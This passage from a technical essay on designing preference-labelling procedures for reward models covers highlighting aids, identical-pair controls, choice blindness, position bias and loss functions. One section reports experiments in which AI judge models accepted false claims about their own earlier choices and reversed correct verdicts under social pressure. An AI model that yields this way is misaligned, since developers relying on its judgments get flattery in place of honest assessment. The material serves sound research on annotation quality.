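In Italian, the highlights seem to have made people edit more everywhere. In Dutch, people edited the highlighted passages about as often as before but made only about half as many changes elsewhere. Each row covers only three translators, so individual habits may explain some of this. Both patterns would matter in annotation, because the Italian one suggests that highlights make people react to differences they would otherwise have let pass, and the Dutch one suggests that people stop reading the unhighlighted text.

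### Splitting the answers into claims

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an aid for collecting preference labels. GPT-4 breaks each response into short claims that each contain one piece of information. The interface lists the two sets of claims side by side and draws links between similar ones. Claims appear in lighter grey the less relevant they are to the user's question. The original responses stay available.

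In the main experiment, 160 people each compared ten pairs of responses, five with the tool and five without. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the existing label in HH-RLHF. The tool raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% (p = 0.03) and added 18 seconds to the average judgment. Among the 138 people who were not always fully certain, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points.

A five-point gain is large at this level of accuracy. Under the Thurstonian formula, 61.6% corresponds to a d′ of 0.42 and 66.3% to 0.60. The number of judgments needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of d′, so one judgment with the tool is about as informative as two without it. The tool therefore saves time overall if an ordinary comparison takes longer than about 18 seconds, which seems likely when each response has at least five sentences.

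The figures are less certain. Everyone judged the same ten pairs, so the gain could be much smaller on others. The HH-RLHF labels used as right answers also contain errors, and Shi and colleagues observe that the tool moved people towards the consensus view, which is no improvement if the earlier annotators had a bad habit. Shi and colleagues also removed the links or the grey shading to see which feature helped. Accuracy was 66.7% with both, 65.7% without links and 63% without shading, but with 108 judgments for each version the margins of error are around nine points, so the ranking is unreliable.

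The shading could make the paracetamol pair harder to judge. A program that scores each claim by its relevance to a question about the dose might rate "many cold remedies contain paracetamol" below the amount and the interval, and print the one sentence that matters in pale grey. The linked lists would still help, because they would show that the caution has no matching claim in the other response.

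One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the whole text, and Shi and colleagues agree that the tool isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Listing the claims also makes them easy to count, which could strengthen a preference for the longer response.

### Letting annotators do the marking

A developer can ask annotators to mark the text themselves instead of having a program choose what stands out. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight what they like and dislike in both responses before they say which is better. This order makes sense because they have to read both responses closely before deciding.

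Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) measured what such marking adds in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. They had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking anything. The researchers deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality.

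| | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side | Choosing without marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

For reward-model labels, the last two columns are the relevant ones to compare. Marking errors before choosing raised agreement noticeably in one language pair and hardly at all in the other. It also costs more. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing without marking is about a third cheaper than marking one translation at a time. All three methods ranked the systems in nearly the same order, so marking seems worth the money only when the developer will use the marks or when individual labels on close pairs matter more than averages.

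The larger effect was on consistency. When two translations contained the same error, annotators who saw them separately marked it the same way in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When annotators saw the translations side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%. Practice may explain part of this increase. The one-at-a-time marks were collected in 2023 and the side-by-side marks in 2024, and consistency also rose by about 20 points between translations that annotators never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side sharpened annotators' standards, but another year of experience could have done the same.

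A program can also suggest the marks. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) filled in likely errors before the annotator started. This cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds with no loss of quality, and they report that annotators showed little tendency to follow the program blindly. The time per error may somewhat overstate the time saved, since a program that suggests many errors can lower the average by increasing the number of marked errors.

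*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked an AI's readings of tables of emissions figures. They let more errors through when rejecting a reading meant the extra work of correcting it. A developer who marks differences in advance should therefore make it as easy to dismiss a mark as to accept it.

### References and critiques

For text, the closest equivalent to AIC-3's source image is a trustworthy answer that annotators can see. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface that displays retrieved reference notes beside the responses, so that annotators don't have to rely on intuition about the facts. The paper doesn't report how much the notes helped. A leaflet from a paracetamol packet would alert an annotator to the missing caution without any comment on either response. But annotators might also favor a response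 merely because it resembles the leaflet.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested different kinds of help for people checking whether sentences were factually correct. Search results alone made no difference, and neither did a debate between AI systems. People did best when they saw the AI's reasoning together with its verdict. With that help, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, and there was no sign that they followed the AI too readily when it was wrong.

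Two other studies also found that AI assistance helped more than it hurt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the better of two kinds of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and made no significant difference on those it got wrong. The other kind, which helped with subtasks, did 25 points worse than the first on questions the AI got right, so breaking a task into parts doesn't automatically make it easier. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that some people reviewing legal documents followed bad advice, but that the gains from good advice were larger.

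All of these tasks have right answers, so the researchers could measure the harm. In preference labelling, nobody can tell whether an annotator agreed with an AI critique because it pointed out something real or just because they were shown it. In the second case, the reward model will learn the preferences of the AI that wrote the critique, which the developer could have collected directly from that AI for much less money.

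Higher agreement between raters doesn't show that their judgments are better either. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove very little, but they illustrate a problem with using agreement to audit labels. People who have read the same critique no longer judge independently, so their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right.

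A safer method is to ask annotators for a choice first, then show them the critique, let them change their answer, and store both answers. Annotators may stick to their first choice out of pride, but the developer can see how many labels changed after the critique, and in which direction.

### Training the judges

The developer can also leave the responses as they are and try to make the judges more perceptive, for example by telling them whether each answer was right. Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues tested this in *Impact of feedback on crowdsourced visual quality assessment with paired comparisons* (2024), where online workers had to say which of two images was uncompressed. Each worker did 120 comparisons with immediate feedback and the same 120 without it. The analysis covered the 149 of 200 workers who passed the quality checks.

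Feedback made no difference to accuracy, which was 68.8% with it and 68.9% without. Workers were an eighth of a second faster per answer with feedback, and did not improve over the session in either condition. But 97% of them preferred having feedback, so it may be worth providing anyway.

This result is weaker evidence against feedback on text than it seems. All the participants had already practised on six examples with feedback, and they had little left to learn because they were limited by what their eyes could resolve. An annotator who misses the caution, by contrast, can see it but isn't looking for it. Showing them what they missed might change how they read the next answer, although none of these experiments tested that.

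To give annotators feedback, the developer needs some comparisons with known answers. The developer can create these by planting differences, for instance by deleting a warning or changing a dose, and then ask annotators what differs before asking which response is better. Feedback on what differs trains annotators to notice differences, but feedback on which response is better may only teach them the developer's preferences. That is fine if the developer wants to apply a fixed standard, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their summaries, but not if the labels are supposed to show what the annotators themselves value.

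### When the highlight creates the preference

The most serious danger of these aids is that they can make a trivial difference look important. Suppose two paracetamol answers both contain the caution and differ only in that one has "every 4 to 6 hours" and the other "every four to six hours". Most people would not notice, and a vote would come out near 50–50. If those words are highlighted in yellow, an annotator will suspect that they matter, look for a reason and perhaps decide that numerals are easier to scan. If 70% then choose the numerals, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of 0.85, and the reward model learns to value numerals more than twice as much as the caution was valued in the 58–42 vote.

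AIC-3 is less exposed to this problem because it doubles every pixel difference, so a faint blur still looks fainter than a strong one. Colouring changed words doesn't keep differences in proportion, and can even make a minor change look larger than a serious one. Rewording a harmless sentence may colour fifteen words, while dropping the "not" from "do not take with other products containing paracetamol" colours one.

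Annotators should be less likely to overrate a trivial difference if, before choosing, they are asked to name it and say whether it could change what the user does. Someone who has just written "numerals instead of words, no effect" will find it harder to justify a strong preference.

### A conversion step for text

A preference share collected with highlighting isn't comparable with one collected without it. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, make the same point about images: a JND depends on the viewing conditions, so anyone who reports one should say what they were. AIC-3 solves this with its plain comparisons. Nothing in the work on text aids does quite the same job, though Sarti and colleagues come close by checking their highlights against translators who had not seen them. A version for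 preference labels might run as follows:

1. Sort the pairs by the kind of difference, such as an added caution, a changed fact, wording or layout.
2. Collect judgments with highlighting on all the pairs.
3. Have other annotators judge a random subset of each kind without highlighting, with the same answer options.
4. For each kind, estimate the factor by which d′ shrinks when the highlighting goes away. It is best to fit both sets of judgments in one model, as Sneyers and colleagues do for images. Otherwise, errors about which response wins with highlighting will make the plain preference look too weak.
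5. Check the factors on pairs that played no part in the estimate.

The separate factors are necessary because the conversion differed between photographs and compression methods even in images, where the exaggeration is the same everywhere. Estimating them also takes many judgments. If, in plain reading, 58% of people prefer the response with the caution, the developer needs about 240 judgments, each on a different pair, just to have an 80% chance of showing that the preference exists. Five kinds of difference would take about 1,200.

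The next table shows what might come out, with invented percentages.

| Kind of difference | Prefer the favourite, highlighted | Same, plain | d′ highlighted | d′ plain | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 70% | 54% | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Added caution | 84% | 58% | 1.41 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The two factors are almost the same, but for different reasons. The preference about wording shrinks because highlighting had created most of it, while the preference for the caution shrinks because people who aren't looking for the caution miss it. Converting both would remove the false preference but also the true one, which the developer used highlighting to find.

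For image compression, the plain scale is always the right target because damage that nobody can see does no harm. In an AI response, however, a missing caution can do harm even if nobody notices that it is missing. The developer therefore has to decide, for each kind of difference, whether the reward model should learn what people prefer in ordinary reading or what they prefer after seeing all the differences. Plain judgments seem right for wording and layout, whose value depends on how they strike a reader, while highlighted judgments seem right for warnings and facts. The developer should decide this before collecting votes, with a pharmacist's help for medical answers, because nobody can tell from the votes which differences are dangerous.

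People may reverse their preference on some pairs. For example, they might prefer the longer of two answers until they see from the list of claims that the extra length is repetition. A shrinking factor cannot describe a reversal, so the developer would do better to read these pairs than to apply the factor to them.

Exaggerated image comparisons take less time than plain ones, so a tester can use them for most of the work and collect a few plain ones for the conversion. Aids for text, however, have mostly made each judgment slower. DxHF, for example, added 18 seconds. It therefore makes sense to start with plain judgments and add highlighting only for pairs that annotators call equal or disagree on, since they may have missed a sentence.

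## Finding preferences that the procedure itself creates

Highlighting can turn a trivial difference into a preference, but people also report preferences when there is no difference. Sensory scientists measure this by serving two samples of one product in the same way they would serve two different products. They call this an identical pair or a placebo pair, and usually describe the samples as "putatively identical" because two samples of a product, such as two potato chips, are never quite alike. If people still prefer one sample, the cause is chance or the procedure.

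### Why people prefer one of two identical things

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of identical samples. In the main experiments, people tasted two samples of the same potato chips and wrote down which they preferred, or that they had no preference. Only about 30% chose "no preference", regardless of where that option appeared on the answer sheet. Koreans chose it less often than Americans.

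The most likely reason is the wording of the question. "Which do you prefer?" implies that there is something to prefer, and people try to help by giving an answer. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, add that people can feel they have a preference, or ought to be able to form one, before they have seen the options. Paid annotators may feel this more strongly than shoppers, because their job is to find the better response and repeatedly answering "no preference" could look lazy.

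When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference" instead of one, the share of "no preference" answers rose to as much as 60%. The extra options may have caused this increase without making people more honest. Someone who ticked boxes at random would choose "no preference" 33% of the time when it is one option in three, and 60% of the time when it is three in five, which is close to the observed results. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge" may still be worth having, but simply adding them will probably raise the number of ties, so a developer has to measure false preferences with the same buttons that annotators use in the real task.

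The answers also depend on who is tasting. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese six pairs of grapefruit juices. In three of the pairs, the two juices were identical. Americans answered "no preference" on 24% of the identical pairs and Japanese on 9%. Neither group clearly favoured the first sample or the one with the higher code number, so false preferences can be common even when no position bias is visible.

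Another approach is to have people rate each sample and infer the preference from the two ratings. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, tried this with chips, orange juice and cookies. Most people reported false preferences on the identical pairs. A nine-point scale of liking produced slightly fewer of these than asking directly, and a six-point scale that mixed liking with willingness to buy produced the fewest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the six-point scale having fewer categories, not to its wording. Two ratings are more likely to match by chance on a shorter scale, which hides small real preferences as well as false ones.

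### Comparing the real pair with the identical pair

Testers can use an identical pair to learn what answers to expect when nobody has a real preference. In *Be your own placebo*, Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony (2007) described a double test for this purpose, in which each person judges both a real pair and an identical one.

Suppose 200 annotators judge the two paracetamol responses, with and without the caution. They also judge a control pair, which consists of two wordings of one response that a pharmacist has found equivalent. Annotators can answer "left", "right" or "no preference", and half of them see the responses in each pair in reverse order. On the control pair, 78 choose the left response, 62 choose the right, and 60 have no preference.

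Raters may be slightly more likely to choose the response on the left. Since the caution appears on each side equally often, this would help both paracetamol responses equally. If raters had no real preference between them, the developer should therefore expect about 70 votes for each and 60 for neither. The next table compares three possible results with that baseline.

| Result on the real pair | Prefer the caution | No preference | Prefer the other | Real preference for the caution | Real preference against it |
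|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the baseline | 72 | 58 | 70 | 2% | 1% |
| Opposed camps | 84 | 32 | 84 | 23% | 23% |
| A lean to the caution | 104 | 44 | 52 | 26% | 0% |

The last two columns come from a simple model. People with a real preference always report it, and everyone else answers as they did on the control pair. If q is the share of people with a real preference, then

share answering "no preference" = 0.30 × (1 − q)

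With opposed camps, 32 of 200 annotators (16%) reported no preference, so q, the share with a real preference, is 47%. The other 53% report a false preference 70% of the time, which adds 19 percentage points to each side. Subtracting those from the 42% who voted each way leaves 23% on each side with a real preference. In the bottom row, 52% of annotators said they preferred the caution, but only about half of them really did.

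A developer who looked only at the 84–84 vote would think that annotators were indifferent. The evidence against this is that only 32 people were undecided, compared with 60 on the control pair. Since the same people judged both pairs, the right test counts those whose answer changed. Say 40 people had no preference only on the control pair, and 12 only on the real pair. McNemar's test then gives

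z = (40 − 12) / √(40 + 12) = 3.9

Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 tests. The estimate of q is much less certain, with a 95% interval from roughly 26% to 61%.

If the order is balanced, false preferences fall equally on both responses, so the developer can still test in the usual way whether 104 votes against 52 differ from an even split. The developer needs the identical pair to find out how many people have a preference at all, and to detect preferences that cancel out.

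A Thurstonian analysis is another way to separate the same things. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023) show how to use sensR to estimate d′ and the width of the undecided zone from the three counts. For the bottom row of the table, their formulas give a d′ of 0.49 and boundaries at ±0.42. The control pair gives boundaries at ±0.54. If annotators applied the same boundaries to both pairs and all had the same d′, about 57 people would have been undecided on the real pair, but only 44 were. This suggests that some annotators have a clear preference and others have none. Estimates from small samples are imprecise. In an example with only ten answers, Christensen and colleagues get a d′ of 0.77 with a standard error of 0.54.

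Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, model the real and identical pairs together to estimate both the preference and the response bias. Zhang, Halim and colleagues (2016), in *Paired Preference Tests*, collected graded preferences for potato chips. They calculated a separate d′ for each of the two camps by comparing its answers on the real pair with its answers on a pair of identical chips. This method would suit the middle row of the table, where a single average d′ would be zero.

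Running a control pair is usually more reliable than taking the 30% from a published study, though it costs more. Sensory scientists call such a published figure an *identicality norm*. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that a test based on a norm gives far too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If the norm comes from 200 other people and the developer treats it as exact, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 17% of the time. With a norm from 2,000 people, the rate is 6%.

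A norm from the wrong population is worse. By Hasegawa and colleagues' figures, 200 Japanese annotators would give about 18 "no preference" answers on an identical pair. Someone who expected the American rate of 24%, or 48 answers, would wrongly conclude with great confidence that the annotators had real preferences. Ties between similar models can't supply the baseline either, because two equally good models still write different answers, and many votes for one answer over the other may reflect real preferences. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 21% between nearly equal models on Chatbot Arena, compared with 11% overall.

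All of this requires a "no preference" option. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025) allows either that option or forced choice. When raters must choose between two identical responses, they all have to state a false preference, so the pair can only show whether they favor one side.

### Removing the people who report false preferences

The identical pair can also be used to screen people. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes leaving out the answers of consumers who state a preference on the identical pair. The drawback is that few people remain; *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014) puts the share at 20–35% of the original sample, which would be 40 to 70 of the 200 annotators.

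Annotators who pass this screen may not be better judges. If every annotator has the same 30% chance of answering "no preference" on a pair of identical responses, screening on one pair keeps a random 30% of them and removes the rest without improving the pool. Giving all annotators a second pair of identical responses would test this. About 30% will answer "no preference" both times if the answer is a lasting habit of certain people, but only 9% will if it is chance.

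People may not be so consistent. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues had 90 consumers compare two kinds of potato chips and two fruit drinks by three methods, each of which included some identical samples. As a group, people preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time. But many individuals' answers changed from one method to the next, even when they had been consistent within a method. Group results therefore seem safer to act on than conclusions about one person.

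Screening also changes whose preferences count. At the rates Hasegawa and colleagues found, screening 100 Americans and 100 Japanese would keep 24 Americans and 9 Japanese, so a balanced panel would become nearly three-quarters American. This could harm a reward model more than the false preferences would, because those tend to cancel out when the order is random.

Changing what the question implies is a gentler remedy. Sung and colleagues found that some answer options about buying, rather than liking, reduced the number of people they had to remove. Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to state a preference, after which 80–90% of consumers passed. This is a large improvement, but only for identical pairs, and people who feel encouraged to report no preference might also suppress a weak preference that is real. Instructions for annotators could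 say that some pairs contain no meaningful difference and that spotting them is part of the job. The developer should then include some pairs with small differences that matter, such as a missing caution, and check that annotators still report them.

### When a third sample adds a bias

Some sensory scientists tried to build the control into the test by serving three samples, two of them identical. In the triadic preference test, the analysis excludes anyone who reports a preference between the identical two. The duo-trio difference-preference test adds a preference question to the duo-trio test. Both designs were supposed to give more cautious results than a simple paired test.

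When a preference test uses two matching samples and one different one, people tend to disfavor the odd one. Kim and Lee (2015), in *Duo‐Trio Difference‐Preference Test with Two Replications*, found this bias among 208 consumers of fermented milk, who in their first test preferred whichever sample they had matched to the reference. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, then tested for it with 256 consumers and two pairs of orange juices, chosen because they were hard to tell apart and unlikely to produce real preferences. The bias appeared in the triadic test and in both versions of the duo-trio test. They conclude that the triadic test is invalid unless the tester repeats it.

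Repeating the test with the samples' roles swapped helps show whether a preference is real. Suppose a taster gets juice A twice and B once, then B twice and A once. Someone who only dislikes the odd sample will prefer A the first time and B the second, whereas someone who prefers A will choose it both times. Yoon and colleagues found less bias when they analysed each person's repeated answers this way. However, someone who picks at random between A and B also has a 50% chance of choosing the same juice twice, and the method requires six samples, while two ordinary pairs require four.

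The same thing could happen in annotation whenever people see more than two responses at once. If two answers are in plain paragraphs and one uses bullet points, the bulleted one may lose because it stands out, but it might win beside two other bulleted answers. Nobody seems to have tested this on text. Showing responses in pairs avoids the problem, and including an extra response adds little that a separate control pair would not.

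### Choices that people defend without having made them

Choice blindness occurs when people fail to notice that they have received the option they rejected. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) demonstrated it on 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket. The shoppers chose between two jams and between two teas, then tried each favourite again and explained why they liked it better. For one of the two products, the researchers had secretly turned over a jar with a lid at each end, so the second sample was the one the shopper had rejected. Shoppers objected at once in about 14% of these trials. The figure rises to about a third if it includes shoppers who later claimed to have noticed or who remarked that the taste or smell had changed. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, no more than half of the shoppers noticed anything.

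Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to AI annotation. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page displayed one response, told the worker that this was the one they had selected, and asked why. Four times per person, the page displayed the rejected response. Workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Wu had language models sort the written reasons, and checked their work by hand:

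| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fits the response they did choose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fits the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a reason too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% figure does not measure how many labels are wrong or meaningless, because Wu made each swap after the worker's original choice had been recorded. In 69 cases, the worker's reason still fitted that choice, apparently because the worker remembered what they had liked and didn't read the page closely. Others noticed but didn't say so at the time. Nine people who reported none of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The page showed only one response, with no letter to identify it, and workers who wanted to finish had little reason to complain.

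A missed swap also doesn't show that a person had no preference. Most people can presumably tell grapefruit jam from cinnamon-apple, and many would have a lasting preference. They may lose track of which sample they chose but still prefer the same jam. Similarity does matter, since Hall and colleagues' shoppers noticed more swaps with the least similar pair than with the most similar one. Weak preferences may also have contributed to missed swaps in Wu's experiment, since his workers agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. To find out how stable a preference is, the developer has to show the original pair again later, which Wu suggests as future work.

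The experiment is much better evidence about explanations. In 42 cases people gave specific reasons for preferring a response they had rejected moments earlier, and these reasons were about as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. So a developer can't validate a label by asking for a reason afterwards. This is another argument for asking annotators what differs before they choose. Keeping both responses on the screen should also help. The result also implies that annotators won't catch a software fault that saves the wrong response, even if the next page shows it. Engineers have to test for that by entering known choices and checking what the database contains.

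### Swapped choices and swapped labels in AI systems

Replacing the annotators with AI judges does not remove the problem. Wu had 15 language models choose between responses and explain the choice, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models could still read their earlier answers, so most only had to check them to catch the false claim. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, four models became significantly easier to mislead, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

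Open pressure was far more effective. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but called the other response much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, have since had several successors, so the rates may be out of date. A developer who wants an AI judge's second opinion should probably still ask in a new conversation, without hinting at the answer.

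Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score difference in a model with 86 million parameters. Halving it in a model with two billion parameters took 33%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped and by 4.5 points at 30%. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check does not detect the damage.

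The shrinking score difference is less serious than it sounds, because a correctly fitted reward model should be less confident when its labels are less consistent. If 90 people in 100 prefer A, the Bradley-Terry difference is 2.20. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels reduces the share favouring A to 77% and the difference to 1.22, but the model still ranks A first. The 4.5-point drop in accuracy is larger than it looks, because even completely random labels lower accuracy by only 17.4 points. The model has therefore lost about a quarter of what it had learned.

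When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the model learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences did much less harm. Because Wu reversed every label in the group, the experiment resembles a shared bias that consistently picks the worse response. It overstates the harm from honest guessing, since annotators who see no difference will still guess right about half the time.

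Training may create one kind of shared bias. Wu reports that even a model trained on random labels tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. He contrasts this with 0.16 for clean labels, but that figure uses a different measure of correlation. On that measure, the correlation with length rose to 0.29 when 30% of labels were swapped, then fell back to 0.15 with random labels. Noise may push reward models towards favouring length, but the evidence is less clear than the contrast between 0.39 and 0.16 suggests.

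### An identical pair for text

Identical images worked in the JPEG AIC-3 experiment, but annotators would soon recognise word-for-word copies of a text as a test. Such copies still work as an attention check, since an annotator who strongly prefers one of them hasn't read both. To measure false preferences, the developer needs paraphrases:

1. Rewrite a response with the same facts, warnings, order of points and layout, and with nearly the same length.
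2. Ask a specialist to list every difference in content or tone, and discard the pair if there are any.
3. Mix the remaining pairs into the ordinary work, each in both orders and with the usual answer options.
4. Count the answers by side and by version. If one side wins, annotators have a position habit. If one version wins in both orders, they prefer its wording.

The developer shouldn't select pairs by having people vote on them and keeping those with an even result or many "no preference" answers. That would favor the pairs with the fewest false preferences and make the baseline too low. With 200 judgments, each on a different pair, if the true rate of false preferences is 30%, the measured rate should be within about six points of it.

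Paraphrases can't be perfectly equivalent. Someone may really prefer "every four to six hours" to "at intervals of four to six hours", so the share of people who report a preference is an upper limit on the share whose preference was created by the procedure. To test whether people favor length itself, the developer can pair a response with a padded version that repeats itself and adds no information, then check whether they prefer the padded version.

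The same pairs can be used to check the reward model, which should give both wordings nearly the same score. *reWordBench* (2025) shows that leading reward models could reverse their preference when a few words were changed without altering the meaning.

### Reversing the order

Position alone can produce a strong preference. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

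The effect of response order has generally been smaller in annotation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators chose the second response more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour what they read last. Randomising the order would have ruled out the first explanation. The paper describes the gap as too small to matter much, but an average over all pairs can hide a larger bias in some of them. If the gap came entirely from the closest fifth of the pairs, it would be about 25 points there.

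*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI responses in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order reversed. People and the AI judge each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time. This suggests that order had little effect, although most of those pairs may have been easy to judge.

Some AI judges do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that three small models contradicted themselves in 25%, 44% and 76% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. The paper takes this difference as a sign that position bias depends on the judge. That is probably true, but a gap of four questions out of 29 could easily be chance.

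Annotators also differ from one another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, option A's share of wins ranged from 53% to 70% across annotators, and the share of ties ranged from 0% to 26%. If the order is randomized, a 70% share for one side over a few hundred pairs would be a clear warning of position bias.

Besides balancing the order, a developer can estimate the position bias and remove it. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) does this by adding features of the display to the Bradley-Terry model. In its simplest form, with only position, the model is

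P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b) when A is on the left, and σ(r(A) − r(B) − b) when A is on the right

The hesitant annotator from the indecision model picked the caution 75.7% of the time when it was on the left and 46.1% when it was on the right. On the logistic scale these are 1.14 and −0.16. Half their sum gives a score difference of 0.49, and half their gap gives a position bonus of 0.65. Pooling the two orders would have given a score difference of only 0.44. Position mostly matters when people are undecided, so it is better to estimate the bonus separately for close and clear pairs than to use a single bonus for all of them. *DIAL* (2026) takes a similar approach with AI judges, first removing order effects from their choices and then using a limited number of human comparisons to correct what remains.

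Reversing a pair or repeating it later, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does after three days, doesn't reveal a consistent bias toward some feature of the text. For example, a person who always chooses the longer response will choose it again in both checks. The developer therefore needs the padded versions as well.

### Artifacts, warning signs and remedies

| Artifact | Warning sign | Remedy |
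|---|---|---|
| False preferences | Annotators seldom answer "no preference" on verified paraphrases | Compare real pairs with paraphrases; tell annotators that some pairs are equivalent |
| Effect of the answer options | The share of ties changes when the developer adds a button | Use the same options for the control pairs and the real ones |
| Different use of "no preference" | Tie rates differ between groups judging the same pairs | Measure a separate baseline for each group |
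| Position habit | One side wins more than half the time in random order | Balance the order and estimate a position term |
| Preference for length | A padded version beats the original | Train annotators on padded examples and repeat the check |
| Bias against the odd sample | The response unlike the others loses, whichever one it is | Show pairs, or repeat the test with the roles exchanged |
| Reasons invented afterwards | The reason fits the rejected response | Ask what differs before the choice and keep both responses visible |
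| Wrong response saved | Known test choices do not match the database | Repair the software and discard the affected labels |

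## Turning the judgments into a training signal

Once annotators have judged the pairs, the developer has to choose a loss, a formula that measures how badly the reward model's current scores fit the answers. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. For forced binary choice, the standard loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This formula can't represent ties, grades or "not sure" answers, so paying to collect them only makes sense if another loss can use them.

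### The case for binary labels

The standard loss can recover the strength of a preference even when annotators disagree. Let s be the score of the paracetamol response with the caution minus the score of the other, and suppose that 58 of 100 annotators choose the response with the caution. Each vote for it pushes s up by 1 − σ(s), and each vote against it pushes s down by σ(s). When σ(s) reaches 0.58, the 58 upward pushes of 0.42 cancel the 42 downward pushes of 0.58. Training therefore settles at s = 0.32, the right value for a 58% preference.

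Labels on close pairs also give the most information about the size of the gap, s. Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. If annotators choose the better response with probability p, one label carries information p(1 − p) about s, which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. After n independent labels, the standard error of s is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)).

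| Chance of choosing the better response | Score gap | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 | Labels to establish which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.32 | 0.244 | about 100 | about 240 |
| 76% | 1.15 | 0.182 | about 140 | 21 |
| 92% | 2.44 | 0.074 | about 340 | 7 |

The last column uses the same approximation as the difference tests, with an 80% chance of success. Its trend is the reverse of the previous column's. An error of 0.2 hardly matters when the gap is 2.44, but when the gap is 0.32 it leaves real doubt about which response is ahead. So close pairs give the most information about the size of a gap but the least about its direction.

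Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, make a similar case for close pairs when the scores come from a neural network. They prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated gap between two scores, with p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. They recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because a small error in p becomes a large error in the gap when p is near 0 or 1. An error of one percentage point changes the gap by 0.04 when p is 50% but by about 0.2 when p is 95%.

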